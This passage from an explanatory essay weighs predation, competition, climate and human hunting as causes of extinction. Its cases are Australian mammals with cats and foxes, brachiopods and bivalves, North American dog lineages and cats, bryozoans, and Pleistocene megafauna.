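| Native rodents | 13 | 3 | 10 |
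| Bats | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Shrews | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Ten of the 31 species in the last column were rodents, so being placental was no protection.

In 1919, Charles Hoy, who collected mammals for a museum, wrote from Tamworth in New South Wales that wallabies had overrun the district only three years earlier. They disappeared soon after foxes came. Elsewhere in the state, bettongs, which are small relatives of kangaroos, vanished from each district within five years of the fox's arrival.

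Wallach and Lundgren (2025), in *Review of evidence that foxes and cats cause extinctions*, argue that most of the case against these predators rests on expert opinion. They compared the last confirmed record of each lost population with the predators' estimated arrival. The records did not confirm that the predator arrived before the population disappeared for 44 per cent of the losses blamed on foxes and 20 per cent of those blamed on cats. They also found no studies with population data supporting the claimed threat for about three-quarters of the threatened species that foxes are said to endanger, or for four-fifths of those that cats are said to endanger. When they pooled the available data, threatened mammals were scarcer where there were more foxes, but not where there were more cats.

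Woinarski and colleagues reply that few naturalists visited the outback, so the last record of an animal may be decades older than its extinction. They reanalysed the same dates and found that, on average, the last record came 41 years after cats arrived and 4 years after foxes did. The figure for cats is weak evidence, because they spread so early that almost any later extinction would follow them. The margin of error for foxes includes zero, so that figure fits either very rapid killing or no effect. They also point out that cats and native mammals both multiply after rain in dry country, which could hide the harm cats do and explain the missing correlation.

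Fenced reserves and islands provide better evidence because they allow comparisons with and without the predators. Several native mammals died out on the mainland and survived only on islands that cats and foxes never reached. Vulnerable species usually flourish when conservationists release them where there are no cats or foxes, and usually fail where these predators are present. According to the Biodiversity Council's *Cats and foxes did it* (2026), fenced reserves and islands without cats or foxes now hold 250 populations of 27 threatened species. These populations have grown almost sevenfold on average since 2000.

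Wallach and Lundgren object that such havens differ from the land outside in other ways, and that prey can also increase when people fence out native predators. The second point only shows that native predators can hold prey numbers down too, so it isn't evidence that cats and foxes are harmless. They also describe a study that is hard to explain without predation. Native plains rats were common inside a predator-proof enclosure but became rare right at the fence, although they could pass through it.

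Together with the eyewitness accounts, such evidence makes predation the most likely main cause of most of these losses. But because it shows only what predators do now, it cannot establish what killed off a particular species a century ago, especially one that naturalists hardly studied.

### Why the prey were so vulnerable

The usual explanation is that Australian mammals were naive prey, meaning they had no evolved or learned defence against a new kind of predator. Naive prey might not recognize the predator's scent, or might try to escape in a way that works only against other predators. Species that have lived beside a predator for a long time are more likely to have defences against it, because individuals without them left fewer young.

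Wallach and Lundgren question this. In the experiments they cite, small mammals in Australia reacted to the scent of foxes much as small mammals do in Israel and the United States, where foxes are native. Australia's mammals had also lived with dingoes for three thousand years, and with marsupial predators for much longer. But an animal that recognizes a fox may still fail to escape it. Slow breeding may matter too, since even a wary species cannot replace heavy losses if it has few young.

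Wallach and Lundgren also ask why a cat or fox would hunt a species to extinction when predators usually switch to other food as their prey becomes rare. Rabbits, which Europeans also introduced, may explain this, because they can keep cats and foxes numerous after native prey has become scarce. The predators then eat the remaining native animals whenever they find them. Ecologists would call this apparent competition. When diseases that people released to control rabbits reduced their numbers, cats and foxes also declined, and some native mammals spread back across parts of southern Australia. Fewer rabbits also meant more plants for native mammals to eat, so weaker competition for food may have helped them recover too.

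### Introduced predators and introduced competitors

Introduced predators have done similar damage elsewhere, especially on islands. In 2016 Tim Doherty and colleagues blamed introduced mammalian predators for more than half of the world's modern extinctions of mammals, birds and reptiles. Wallach and Lundgren object that this review, too, relied largely on qualitative judgements.

Introduced competitors seem to cause far fewer extinctions. The ecologist Mark Davis argued this in 2003, and Dov Sax and Steven Gaines reached a similar conclusion about islands in 2008. Introduced predators had eliminated many native animals there, but competition from introduced plants had driven few native plants extinct, even though introductions had roughly doubled the number of plant species on islands.

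If Moravec's rule were true, some of these introduced competitors should have eliminated natives on a large scale. A defender could reply that the introduced plants were not superior, but would need evidence other than the outcome itself.

A better reply is that the extinctions are still to come. Sax and Gaines themselves raised the possibility of an "extinction debt", meaning that some surviving native species are already bound to die out eventually. The competition equations show how slow this could be. Suppose two species need exactly the same resources, and the habitat can support 10 per cent more newcomers than incumbents. Once the newcomers have filled the habitat, the incumbents decline at a tenth of their maximum growth rate. If that maximum is 10 per cent a year, they decline by about 1 per cent a year, and a population of 10,000 takes roughly 900 years to fall to one. Europeans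 have been introducing species to Australia for less than 240 years.

So we cannot conclude from the recent record that competition is harmless. A fox eating a wallaby is also easier to observe than one plant slowly depriving another of light, so competition may look rarer than it is. But slow extinction cannot explain why marsupials have survived beside Australia's native rodents, because the two groups have lived together for millions of years.

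### Are marsupials inferior in general?

There are about 340 living species of marsupial and more than 5,100 of placental. Placentals also have a wider range of body types, including those of whales and bats. This could mean that placentals are better competitors, as Moravec assumed when he credited them with better metabolisms, reproduction and nervous systems.

The evidence is weakest for nervous systems. Sánchez-Villagra's review describes how researchers made a large comparison of brain sizes and, as a result, rejected the idea that marsupials have smaller brains than placentals.

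Many placentals can warm themselves by burning brown fat, which marsupials either lack or do not use in the same way. This helps placentals in cold climates, and only four marsupial species live south of 42°S in South America. But the advantage is limited to the cold, and a higher metabolic rate also requires more food.

The way marsupials reproduce may have limited the bodies they could evolve. A newborn marsupial must usually climb to its mother's teat, so it needs working forelimbs very early, which may have made wings or flippers hard to evolve. Sánchez-Villagra isn't convinced, because animals have often evolved ways around such constraints. Even if he is wrong, a limit on the body shapes marsupials can evolve doesn't make them worse at competing for the food they already eat.

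He puts more weight on geography. Placentals that originated in the north have about 5,010 living species, whereas the southern placental lineages, which include sloths, armadillos and elephants, have only 128. So the imbalance between north and south exists among placentals too, and he links it to the larger area of the northern continents. Area can't be the whole explanation, though, because the northern continents are less than 1.4 times as large as the southern ones (excluding Antarctica), but the placentals that originated there have 39 times as many species.

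Earlier history is also evidence against marsupials being generally inferior to placentals. In North America shortly before the dinosaurs died out, metatherians were more diverse and more abundant than the relatives of placentals living beside them. At a well-studied site in Montana, only one of 11 metatherian species survived the mass extinction 66 million years ago, while most of the placentals' relatives survived. Metatherians thus lost their lead in the north in that extinction, perhaps because they coped less well with sudden cold.

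In South America, metatherians made up more than half of the mammal species at several sites between about 64 and 45 million years ago. Their share had fallen to about 30 per cent by the early Oligocene, after the climate cooled sharply. The rodents and monkeys from Africa are missing from the sites that show this fall, so they probably did not cause it. But native placentals were present throughout, and competition with them may have become harder as the climate changed.

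A few metatherians also survived the mass extinction in North America, Europe and Asia, but later disappeared from those continents, where placentals were abundant. Those losses are closer to what Moravec described, but when Sánchez-Villagra reviewed the subject, nobody had tested whether competition caused them.

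## Fossil rivals: clams and brachiopods, dogs and cats, and two groups of bryozoans

Competition is easier to test in fossil groups that lived beside their supposed rivals for millions of years and left far more remains than South America's predators did. In the sea, clams and their relatives took over from brachiopods, and one group of bryozoans overtook another. On land, two of the three branches of the North American dog family died out after cats arrived. Palaeontologists once attributed all three replacements to the winners' superiority, but modern tests have given a different answer in each case.

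### Clams and brachiopods

Clams, mussels, oysters and scallops are bivalves, a class of molluscs. Brachiopods look like bivalves, and they also have two shells and strain food from the water, but they belong to a separate phylum. Brachiopods were among the most common animals on the Palaeozoic sea floor. Today bivalves are far more diverse, and most people have never seen a living brachiopod.

The traditional explanation was that bivalves were better built and gradually displaced brachiopods. Bivalves do have advantages that biologists can measure without looking at which group won. For example, *Automatic identification and morphological comparison of bivalve and brachiopod fossils* cites evidence that, where algae are dense, bivalves feed more efficiently than the main group of brachiopods.

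In 1980, Stephen Jay Gould and Bradford Calloway challenged the view that bivalves had gradually displaced brachiopods, calling the two groups "ships that pass in the night". They found that the groups' diversity had followed similar patterns through the Palaeozoic, whereas steady displacement should have made one rise as the other fell. The switch came in the mass extinction at the end of the Permian, about 252 million years ago. Brachiopods lost much more of their diversity than bivalves did, so the two groups started the Mesozoic from very different positions.

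Jack Sepkoski, who had adapted the competition equations to fossils, thought the equations could still explain the two histories. In his model, each increase in bivalve diversity slowed the growth of brachiopod diversity. In 2015, Lee Hsiang Liow and colleagues partly revived the idea of competition. Using Granger causality, they found that bivalve extinctions helped predict the appearance of new brachiopod genera, as we would expect if bivalves had been preventing new brachiopods from evolving.

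But brachiopod extinctions predicted new brachiopods too. A mass extinction kills members of both groups, and both then produce many new genera as they recover. Bivalve extinctions would therefore predict a brachiopod recovery even if neither group affected the other. Reitan and Liow later analysed several series together, and the link between bivalve extinctions and new brachiopods persisted. But in their best model, new brachiopods also "caused" new bivalves, which is hard to explain by competition.

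The most detailed test so far is Guo and colleagues' *Bayesian analyses indicate bivalves did not drive the downfall of brachiopods*. They estimated rates from about 332,000 fossil occurrences of more than 5,900 genera. For the Permian to the Jurassic (299 to 143 Ma), they also checked the name and dates of every genus and added about 6,000 records from China.

During the end-Permian extinction, brachiopods died out at almost twice the rate of bivalves. Several brachiopod orders disappeared, while all the main groups of bivalves survived. The team then looked only at the brachiopod orders that survived or arose later. After the initial crash, these showed no long-term decline, and by the Middle to Late Jurassic they were as diverse as they had been in the Permian. Brachiopods as a whole look so much less successful after the extinction largely because many of their most diverse orders were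 gone.

Guo and colleagues attribute the apparent competition between bivalves and brachiopods to both groups recovering from the same mass extinctions. In their birth–death model, new brachiopod genera appeared more slowly when there were more bivalve genera. But new bivalve genera also appeared more slowly at those times, and the pattern was present only in periods that included the aftermath of a mass extinction. The association was also with bivalves that lived buried in the sediment, although most brachiopods lived on the surface of the sea floor and their closest competitors should have been the bivalves that lived there too.

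In the model, high temperatures were associated with slower origination in brachiopods but not in bivalves. The sea became extremely hot after the end-Permian extinction. Bivalves diversified immediately, while brachiopods took about two million years longer and diversified mostly after the water had cooled.

Steven Stanley had blamed predators instead. Brachiopods did go extinct faster when there were more kinds of predator, but new kinds of brachiopod also appeared faster. When predators diversified further in the Cenozoic, brachiopods suffered no obvious extra losses.

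This is strong evidence that bivalves did not cause the brachiopods' collapse, but weaker evidence that they never held brachiopods back. The tests of possible causes stop at the end of the Jurassic. Much of today's difference in diversity arose later, when bivalves diversified rapidly and brachiopods did not. Guo and colleagues leave open what suppressed brachiopod origination then. They also accept that the two can compete locally. In one set of cage experiments, mussels raised brachiopods' death rate, especially where there were no predators. But brachiopods are still much more abundant than bivalves in some parts of the sea.

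### The advantage of being there first

A species that already occupies a niche has an advantage over a newcomer, even one with a better body plan, because it is numerous and adapted to local conditions, while the newcomer starts out rare and may be adapted to somewhere else. In 1991 Michael Rosenzweig and Robert McCord argued that superior clades therefore seldom drive the species of an older clade extinct. More often an incumbent species dies out for some other reason, and the newer clade is more likely than the older one to produce the species that fills its niche. They called this incumbent replacement. In their example, turtles that can pull their heads into their shells replaced turtles that could not, on different continents at different times.

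On this view, the rate at which incumbents die out limits the speed of the replacement. Suppose an older clade has 100 species, each in its own niche and each lasting five million years on average. Suppose also that the newer clade fills every vacancy. After t million years, the number of niches that the older clade still holds is:

N = 100 × e^(−t/5)

That leaves about 37 species after five million years and 14 after ten. A catastrophe that killed 80 of the 100 would do at once what would otherwise take eight million years, which is why such replacements tend to coincide with mass extinctions. In this example, the newcomers only prevent the older clade from replacing the species it loses, without making any of its existing species die out sooner.

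Incumbent replacement has features of both active displacement and passive replacement. Something other than the rival group empties the niche, as in passive replacement, but competition determines which group fills it.

Mammals are the best-known example of newcomers that had to wait for the incumbents to die out. They lived alongside dinosaurs for well over 100 million years, and most of them stayed small. They evolved into whales, bats and large plant-eaters only after a meteorite impact 66 million years ago had helped to remove every dinosaur except the birds. *The role of species competition in biodiversity* (2015), a report on Phys.org, quotes researchers who call this "an iconic example of passive replacement". Any advantages mammals already had in metabolism, reproduction or nervous systems did not enable them to displace the dinosaurs. But the timing doesn't show how dinosaurs held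 mammals back. Dinosaurs may have eaten the food that larger mammals would have needed, or they may have preyed on the mammals.

The idea fits clams and brachiopods less well. Steele-Petrović thought bivalves had blocked the brachiopods' return after mass extinctions, and bivalves were much more abundant just after the end-Permian one. Yet brachiopods diversified again alongside bivalves within a few million years of that extinction, and once more in the Middle Jurassic.

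A recent study of skeletons suggests that modern land predators also got their chance from an extinction. About 34 million years ago, the climate changed fairly quickly from warm and stable to cooler and more seasonal. In a University of Washington interview, *From mongoose-like to lions, tigers, bears* (2025), the biologist Chris Law calls this the "first release point" for modern carnivorans because it eliminated most of the early carnivores that had competed with them. The skeletons of different families, such as dogs and cats, then began to diverge. According to the summary published with the data for *Long-fuse evolution of carnivoran skeletal phenomes through the Cenozoic*, skeletons within each family did not diversify much for another 20 million years.

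Early dogs still faced established competitors. Mairin Balisi's thesis, *Carnivory in the Oligo-Miocene*, suggests that bears, bear-dogs (a separate, extinct family) and the cat-like nimravids may have monopolized the niche for large carnivores. Dogs became large, specialized meat-eaters only later.

### Three kinds of dog, and the arrival of cats

The dog family originated in North America about 40 million years ago and split into three subfamilies. The Hesperocyoninae diversified first, followed by the Borophaginae, some of which could crack bones. The Caninae include every living dog, wolf and fox. Balisi and Van Valkenburgh (2020), in *Iterative evolution of large-bodied hypercarnivory in canids benefits species but not clades*, estimated how the rates changed in each:

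| Subfamily | New species | Extinctions | Last species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hesperocyoninae | Slower from about 30 Ma | Faster from about 29 Ma, and again from about 20 Ma | About 14.8 Ma |
| Borophaginae | Nearly constant rate | Faster than new species appeared from about 20 Ma | About 2 Ma |
| Caninae | Gradually faster from 10 Ma | Gradually faster from 10 Ma, at about the same rate as new species | Still living |

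Silvestro, Antonelli and colleagues (2015) make the case for competition in *The role of clade competition in the diversification of North American canids*. They analysed about 1,500 fossil occurrences of 120 dog species, and 744 occurrences of 115 species from five other families: cats, bears, bear-dogs and two families of cat-like sabre-toothed animals. They tested whether each dog subfamily's origination and extinction rates followed changes in climate, body size or the number of rival species.

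Rivals mattered more than climate or body size. In the two extinct subfamilies, competition appeared both to raise extinction rates and to suppress the formation of new species. Alisson (2015), in *Competition for resources caused extinction of canid lineages*, reports an interview with Tiago Quental, one of the study's authors, about which rivals were responsible. Borophagines were smaller than hesperocyonines at first, but as borophagines evolved larger bodies, the two groups probably competed more for the same food. From about 20 million years ago, hesperocyonines went extinct faster. Cats then arrived from Eurasia and added to the competition.

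The borophagines, which had reached 30 to 40 species, declined in turn as cats diversified and the Caninae spread. According to Mental Floss' *Cats Helped Drive Some Early Dogs in North America to Extinction*, cats first appeared in North America about 18.5 million years ago, and the borophagines began their steep decline three million years later, when cats were becoming numerous. Some borophagines probably hunted by ambush, as most cats do. Quental suggests that cats may have been more efficient predators than most of the extinct dogs.

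Cats seem to have had no such effect on the Caninae. Quental attributes this to ecological differences between the two groups. That fits the competition equations, in which species compete less when their niches overlap less. Species of Caninae also died out regularly, but new ones replaced them.

Of the fossil cases so far, this one fits Moravec's rule best, since immigrants arrived and a large group of incumbents declined as the immigrants multiplied. But the process was slow. The last borophagines died out between four and two million years ago, depending on the source, after sharing the continent with cats for about 15 million years. Many species must have arisen, lasted as long as species usually do, and gone extinct in that time. The dog family also survived, and dogs now live on every continent except Antarctica.

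The dates are also a problem. In the table, borophagine species began going extinct faster than new ones appeared at about 20 Ma, slightly before the first cats arrived. Balisi and Van Valkenburgh put the arrival of cats much later, at about 10 Ma, though they may have meant large cats, since they are discussing large meat-eaters. If the borophagines' decline began before cats were common, cats could have made it worse but did not start it. However, the margins of error are wide, and the first immigrant cats probably lived some time before the oldest known fossils.

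### Were the dogs too specialized?

The extinct dogs may have died out because of their own diets. In *Dietary specialization is linked to reduced species durations*, Balisi, Casey and Van Valkenburgh (2018) estimated how long each of 107 extinct dog species lasted and inferred its diet from its skull, jaw and teeth. The longest-lived species tended to have mixed diets, with about 50 to 70 per cent meat. Species that ate much more or much less meat tended to disappear sooner.

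Specialization could also drive a whole subfamily extinct. Each subfamily began with small dogs that ate a mixed diet, and some of their descendants became larger and more carnivorous. As a lineage specializes in meat, it loses the parts of its teeth that grind other food, and lost structures rarely evolve again. Biologists compare this to a ratchet, which turns in only one direction. The lineage's descendants have fewer other foods to turn to if prey becomes scarce. After the lineages that led to large meat specialists appeared in both extinct subfamilies, extinctions increased and eventually outnumbered new species.

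However, Balisi and Van Valkenburgh found little sign that large meat specialists were more likely to die out than other dogs living at the same time. They compared the species that died out with those that survived in each of 17 periods. The species that died out were significantly larger and more carnivorous only at the end of the Pleistocene, when North America lost the dire wolf and two other large species, after people had arrived. Over the full 40 million years, large meat specialists had about the same extinction rate as other dogs.

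That seems inconsistent with the shorter lifespans of specialized species, which should mean a higher extinction rate. Balisi and Van Valkenburgh suggest that the choice of comparison group partly explains the discrepancy. The "other dogs" included small species that ate little meat, which were also short-lived specialists and so raised the group's average extinction rate.

Specialization and competition could also have worked together. A dog that can eat only meat has no other food when cats take its prey. Silvestro and colleagues included body size in their analysis as a proxy for diet and still found that rivals mattered more. But size is a crude measure of diet, so they might have mistaken the effect of teeth that could no longer grind for an effect of cats.

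Climate is another possible cause. Brown University (2015) describes a study in *Nature Communications* that linked changes in dogs' anatomy to the cooling and drying that turned North America's woods into open plains. Ambush hunters need cover, so the loss of woodland could have harmed borophagines, though it would probably have harmed many cats too. Balisi and Van Valkenburgh found that dogs in general went extinct faster as the world cooled, but when they tested the subfamilies separately, the link was significant only for the Caninae, the subfamily that survived.

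### New tests on dogs and other mammals

In *Ecological and spatial overlap indicate interspecific competition during North American canid radiation*, Graciotti, Quental and Gonçalves Neto (2025) estimated which dog species had lived in the same places at the same time, and how similar they were in body size, skull and teeth. They did this because counting rival species doesn't show whether they met or ate the same food. They expected more intense competition to lead to fewer new species and more extinctions.

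They found only the first effect, and only early in the family's history, when dogs were still diversifying. Neither the intensity of competition nor temperature had a detectable link with extinction at any stage. Quental also worked on the 2015 study, so this partly revises his own earlier result. The new finding casts doubt on the claim that borophagines helped kill off the hesperocyonines. But Graciotti and colleagues measured competition only among dogs, so their result has no bearing on whether cats raised the borophagines' extinction rate.

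*High Competition and Selective Extinction*, a broader study by Porto and colleagues, applied similar methods to 17 families of carnivorans in North America and Eurasia over the past 45 million years. It found that competition can have opposite effects at different scales. Competition sometimes slowed the appearance of new species, apparently because niches were full. But where similar species lived close together, it may have encouraged them to diverge in diet or size, which increased diversity. Extinctions at the regional scale were linked more to cooling and habitat change, which eliminated species of some body sizes more than others.

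Researchers now ask the same question about plant-eaters. Nascimento and Pires (2025), in *Open ecosystems expansion, competition, and predation shaped the evolution of Antilocapridae*, concluded that all three factors in their title had affected the pronghorn family, of which only the North American pronghorn survives.

### Bryozoans that grow over one another

Fossils can preserve one bryozoan colony growing over another, which gives researchers a rare way to tell which competitor is superior without relying on which group prospered. Among both fossil and living colonies that encrust rocks and shells, a group called cheilostomes routinely overgrows an older group called cyclostomes.

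Cheilostomes also became the more diverse group. Earlier studies, including one that Scott Lidgard co-wrote in 2000 with Sepkoski and Frank McKinney, explained this by competitive displacement. Lidgard and colleagues tested that explanation again in 2021, using 40,190 fossil occurrences. They estimated that cheilostomes began to outnumber cyclostomes in species at a typical site between about 85 and 75 million years ago, and in genera worldwide between about 77 and 69 million years ago.

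The rates at which genera appeared and went extinct do not support the simple explanation that overgrowth caused the change in diversity. New cheilostome genera were appearing faster than new cyclostome genera well before cheilostomes dominated local sites. If new cheilostomes had been driving out cyclostomes, a rise in the rate of new cheilostome genera should have been followed by fewer new cyclostome genera or more cyclostome extinctions. The team found no good evidence of either.

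They did find signs that the two groups affected each other worldwide, most clearly in their extinction rates. A model in which each group's extinction rate influenced the other's had 44 per cent of the statistical support, compared with 11.4 per cent for a model with no link. But the estimated effects were positive, so when one group lost genera faster, the other tended to do so too. Competition should produce the opposite, because losing a rival should lower a group's extinction rate. A shared disaster would explain the pattern more naturally, although mutual influence had more statistical support than simple correlation. The effects are also too uncertain to interpret with confidence. For example, the estimated effect of cheilostome extinction on cyclostome extinction was 0.52, with a plausible range from −0.35 to 1.21.

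A second link looks more like competition. New cyclostomes may have appeared faster when cheilostomes died out faster, as Liow and her co-authors had reported for brachiopods after bivalve extinctions. If this is real, cheilostomes were slowing the appearance of new cyclostome genera without driving existing ones extinct. But the model with this link had only 1.3 times as much support as the model without any, so the evidence barely favors it.

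Overgrowth could still have had an effect despite the lack of any link between these global rates and each group's share of the species at local sites. A site's species list is only an indirect guide to which group won there. If one aggressive cheilostome species covered most of a reef while ten cyclostome species survived at its edges, cheilostomes would have most of the space but a small share of the species. The team had too few fossil overgrowths to test for this effect directly. Much of the known Late Cretaceous increase in bryozoans also comes from one region, the shallow chalk sea that covered northern Europe. The worldwide pattern might look different if people had searched the tropics and the southern continents as thoroughly.

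Cyclostomes are also still alive. Cheilostomes overtook them, but the worldwide diversity of cyclostomes showed no sustained decline over the past 66 million years as cheilostomes continued to diversify. This is hard to reconcile with Moravec's rule, because the two groups compete for the same surfaces and cheilostomes are observably superior. Lidgard and colleagues suggest that cyclostomes may have survived by avoiding the encounters they would lose, perhaps through the way they reproduce or settle on new surfaces.

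## The loss of large animals after humans arrived

Moravec mentioned in passing that humans have eliminated countless species. That example is much better supported than the South American one. *Toxodon* and *Macrauchenia*, which had survived the arrival of the northern mammals, died out within a few thousand years of people reaching the continent. Large animals disappeared from most of the world over roughly the past 50,000 years.

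Biologists call large animals megafauna, and often set the threshold at about 45 kilograms. *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* (Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues, 2024) reports that only 11 of the 57 species of plant-eating mammal weighing at least a tonne survived. Very few mammals under 10 kilograms died out on the continents.

The table combines their dates with figures from other work. The percentage for Australia comes from *Collagen fingerprinting and sequence analysis provides a molecular phylogeny*, and those for Eurasia and North America from *Large-scale mitogenomic analysis of the phylogeography of the Late Pleistocene cave bear*.

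| Region | Large animals lost | When |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | A moderate number, including an elephant, a giant buffalo and a giant warthog | Spread over a long period, some as late as 6,000 years ago |
| Eurasia | About 36 per cent of large mammal genera | 60,000–5,000 years ago, varying by region |
| Australia | Nearly 90 per cent of land species over 44 kilograms | Mostly 60,000–40,000 years ago |
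| North America | About 72 per cent of large mammal genera | Mostly by about 12,800 years ago |
| South America | All ground sloths, glyptodonts, native ungulates, horses and elephant relatives | Mostly by about 11,600 years ago |
| Madagascar | Elephant birds and other large animals | About 1,000 years ago |
| New Zealand | All moas, which were large flightless birds | About 600 years ago |

Islands went through the same global warming at the end of the last ice age as the continents did. If that warming had killed the megafauna, island species should have died out at about the same time as those on the continents. But sloths survived in the Antilles until about 4,000 years ago, more than 7,000 years after South America's giant sloths died out. New Zealand's moas survived until Polynesians settled there, then died out within a couple of centuries.

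### The arithmetic of overhunting

Hunters can eliminate a slow-breeding species without killing many animals. Suppose a region supports 10,000 elephant-sized animals whose numbers can grow by at most 4 per cent a year, and that hunters kill 5 per cent of them annually. We can take the growth equation that Gause used and subtract the kill:

dN/dt = rN × (K − N) / K − mN

Here r is 0.04, K is 10,000, and m, the share killed each year, is 0.05. Even with plenty of room, the animals can replace only four of every five that the hunters kill. The population falls to 1,000 after about a century and to 100 after about three centuries, and the last animal dies after about 760 years.

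If the hunters are 5,000 people living in 200 bands, each band at first kills five animals every two years. When 1,000 animals remain, a band kills one every four years, and when 100 remain, one every 40 years. People living then would hardly ever meet the animal and could easily fail to notice that hunting was eliminating it.

If m is smaller than r, the population settles at K × (1 − m/r) instead of dying out. The result therefore depends heavily on how fast the animal breeds:

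| Maximum growth per year | Population left if hunters kill 3 per cent a year | Population left if hunters kill 5 per cent a year |
|---|---|---|
| 30 per cent | 90 per cent | 83 per cent |
| 14 per cent | 79 per cent | 64 per cent |
| 4 per cent | 25 per cent | None |

Large animals generally breed slowly, so hunters can wipe out the largest species even if they kill the same share of every species. The middle row uses the growth rate that *Why it is easier to date Quaternary extinctions than human colonizations* (Surovell, 2026) gives for a plant-eater of about 700 kilograms, the size of an extinct North American camel.

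### Hunters with other food

Predators that depend on one kind of prey starve as it becomes scarce, which gives the remaining prey a chance to recover. People could eat something else, as Australia's cats and foxes could eat rabbits. In the example above, there are still 5,000 hunters when only 100 animals remain, so each animal is as likely to be killed as before.

Surovell simulated this for a population of 100,000 camels. A hundred people arrive, their numbers grow by up to 1 per cent a year towards a limit of 10,000, and each person kills an average of 0.75 camels a year. The camels can replace at most 3,500 animals a year, and about 4,700 people would kill that many. The human population reaches that size after roughly 450 years, and the camels are extinct after 514.

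Surovell ran the simulation 10,000 times with varied assumptions, and the prey died out in 99.1 per cent of runs. The result isn't independent evidence of overhunting, because Surovell designed the simulation to study extinctions caused by hunters. It also assumes that people keep killing the same number of animals each year however rare the animals become, which makes the final collapse too fast.

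In *Bioenergetic trophic trade‐offs determine mass‐dependent extinction thresholds across the Cenozoic*, Yeakel, Hutchinson and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion with a model based on how much energy animals of different sizes need. They gave predators a second food supply that never ran out. As the predators relied more on this food, their numbers grew, and the largest plant-eaters collapsed first. The researchers suggest that even a small amount of plant food could have allowed Pleistocene people to eliminate the biggest animals. However, the model represents predators in general and leaves out weapons and cooperation.

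### The case against people

Svenning and colleagues think humans were the main cause and climate made little difference. Their best argument is that the climate had changed as severely many times before. Elephants and their relatives lived in Europe continuously for 18 million years and in North America for 16 million, through repeated ice ages, but disappeared from both continents around the end of the last one. Earlier climate changes did cause extinctions, but those weren't concentrated among large animals.

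Surviving species provide separate evidence. *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna* (Bergman et al., 2023) estimates the past population sizes of 139 living species from variation in their genomes. Populations fell in 91 per cent of them, and larger species declined most. It estimates that the world's total number of large animals has fallen by 92 to 95 per cent over the past 50,000 years. If climate or disease had removed only the extinct species, many survivors should have benefited from having fewer competitors.

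The declines fit the spread of *Homo sapiens* better than they fit changes in climate. But they became widespread between 76,000 and 32,000 years ago, and even the later date is well before most evidence of people in the Americas. So either the method dates some declines too early, or human hunters did not start all of them.

Sandom, Faurby and colleagues (2014), in *Global late Quaternary megafauna extinctions linked to humans, not climate change*, compared losses country by country. Losses were heaviest where no earlier human species had lived and lighter where such species had a long history. This agrees with the other two works, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because Svenning helped write the 2014 study and Bergman helped write the review.

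### What the first Americans ate

*Extinct megafauna dominated human subsistence in southern South America* (Prates, Medina and Perez, 2025) examines animal bones from 20 archaeological collections. According to Popular Archaeology's *Extinct South American megafauna were a staple*, the remains date from 13,000 to 11,600 years ago, and extinct megafauna dominated 15 of the collections. This challenges archaeologists' long-held doubt that people in South America hunted megafauna often enough to matter. Archaeology Magazine's *What Happened to South America’s Megafauna?* adds that smaller animals, such as deer and guanacos, became regular food only after the large ones had gone. If so, people switched to other prey, as Surovell's simulation assumes.

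Ben Potter, James Chatters and colleagues extended the comparison to 50 sites from Alaska to South America. They calculated that three early cultures got 83 to 88 per cent of their food from mammoths, giant sloths and other very large plant-eaters (University of Alaska Fairbanks, *First Americans hunted largest game through Western Hemisphere*). These animals were rare in the landscape but common at the sites, while the opposite was true of rabbits. Large animals disappeared from Alaska about 13,300 years ago, from the rest of North America by 12,800, and from South America by about 11,600, the same order in which people had spread.

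Bones reveal little about how much plant food people ate, and large bones survive better than small ones. Stone tools beside a skeleton don't prove that people killed the animal. Múlt-kor's *Mégsem a túlvadászat okozhatta a mamutok kipusztulását* (2026) reports a study arguing that the Clovis people of North America may have scavenged some of the mammoths found with their tools.

Fernández-Jalvo, Marin-Monfort and colleagues (2026), in *Smilodon sabertooth bite marks, new perspectives on prey-predator models*, doubt that hunting alone explains the losses in the Pampas. At three archaeological sites there, they report evidence of butchery on only a giant sloth, a horse and an extinct relative of llamas. At a nearby fossil site, they identified *Smilodon* bite marks on five kinds of megafauna, and they conclude that the cat put more pressure on these animals than people did. But tooth marks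 and cut marks show which species a predator ate, not how many animals it killed. The prey had also survived predation by *Smilodon* for a very long time. If they could barely replace those losses, far fewer additional kills by people could have driven them to extinction.

### The case for climate

In *Climate change, not human population growth, correlates with Late Quaternary megafauna declines*, Stewart, Carleton and Groucutt (2021) found that declines in North America's large animals followed changes in climate, not growth in the human population. Svenning and colleagues had concluded the opposite. In *Population reconstructions for humans and megafauna suggest mixed causes*, Broughton and Weitzel (2018) estimated human and animal populations from radiocarbon dates, assuming that larger populations leave more remains to date. They linked three extinctions to hunting and five to climate.

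Such dates are a poor guide to when the first hunters arrived. In Surovell's simulation, estimates based on 30 dates for each species were off by a median of 58 years for the camels' extinction but 486 years for the arrival of people, because the first settlers were few and left little behind. In more than half the runs, the camels appeared to have died out before people came. A study that finds no link with human numbers may therefore have missed the period when hunting mattered most.

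Some declines are harder to blame on people. Ancient DNA from soil in the Yukon shows that large animals there became much scarcer between 21,000 and 14,500 years ago. Svenning and colleagues treat this as evidence against climate as the cause, because the decline preceded the loss of the cold grassland where mammoths lived. But the early cultures in Potter's study date back only about 14,000 years. Unless people arrived much earlier, they can't have caused most of that decline.

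Australia has the weakest direct evidence of hunting. Archer, Akerman and colleagues (2025), in *Australia's First Peoples*, re-examined a cut on the shin bone of an extinct kangaroo, which Archer had earlier helped to present as a sign of butchery. Scans showed that the bone had already dried and cracked when somebody cut it, so the person was probably collecting a fossil. There is now no firm evidence that people killed any of Australia's extinct megafauna. But few Australian archaeological sites are old enough to preserve such evidence. Spores of fungi that grow on dung also became much rarer at one Australian site about 41,000 years ago, when the climate was fairly stable.

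Together, climate change and hunting can also cause an extinction that neither would cause alone. If a species can grow by at most 6 per cent a year and hunters kill 5 per cent, its population settles at about 17 per cent of its former size. If drought then reduces its maximum growth to 4 per cent, the same rate of hunting eliminates it. Potter similarly sees hunting as a major cause, with climate change making the animals more vulnerable. That seems the most reasonable conclusion for the Americas. For the world as a whole, the timing of extinctions on islands and the survival of large animals through earlier ice ages point to people as the more important cause.

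### Why Africa lost less

The usual explanation is that African animals evolved alongside human hunters and adapted as the hunters became more skilled, while animals elsewhere were naive prey. People were eating very large animals in Africa early on. *Earliest evidence of elephant butchery at Olduvai Gorge* (2026) describes butchery in Tanzania from well over a million years ago.

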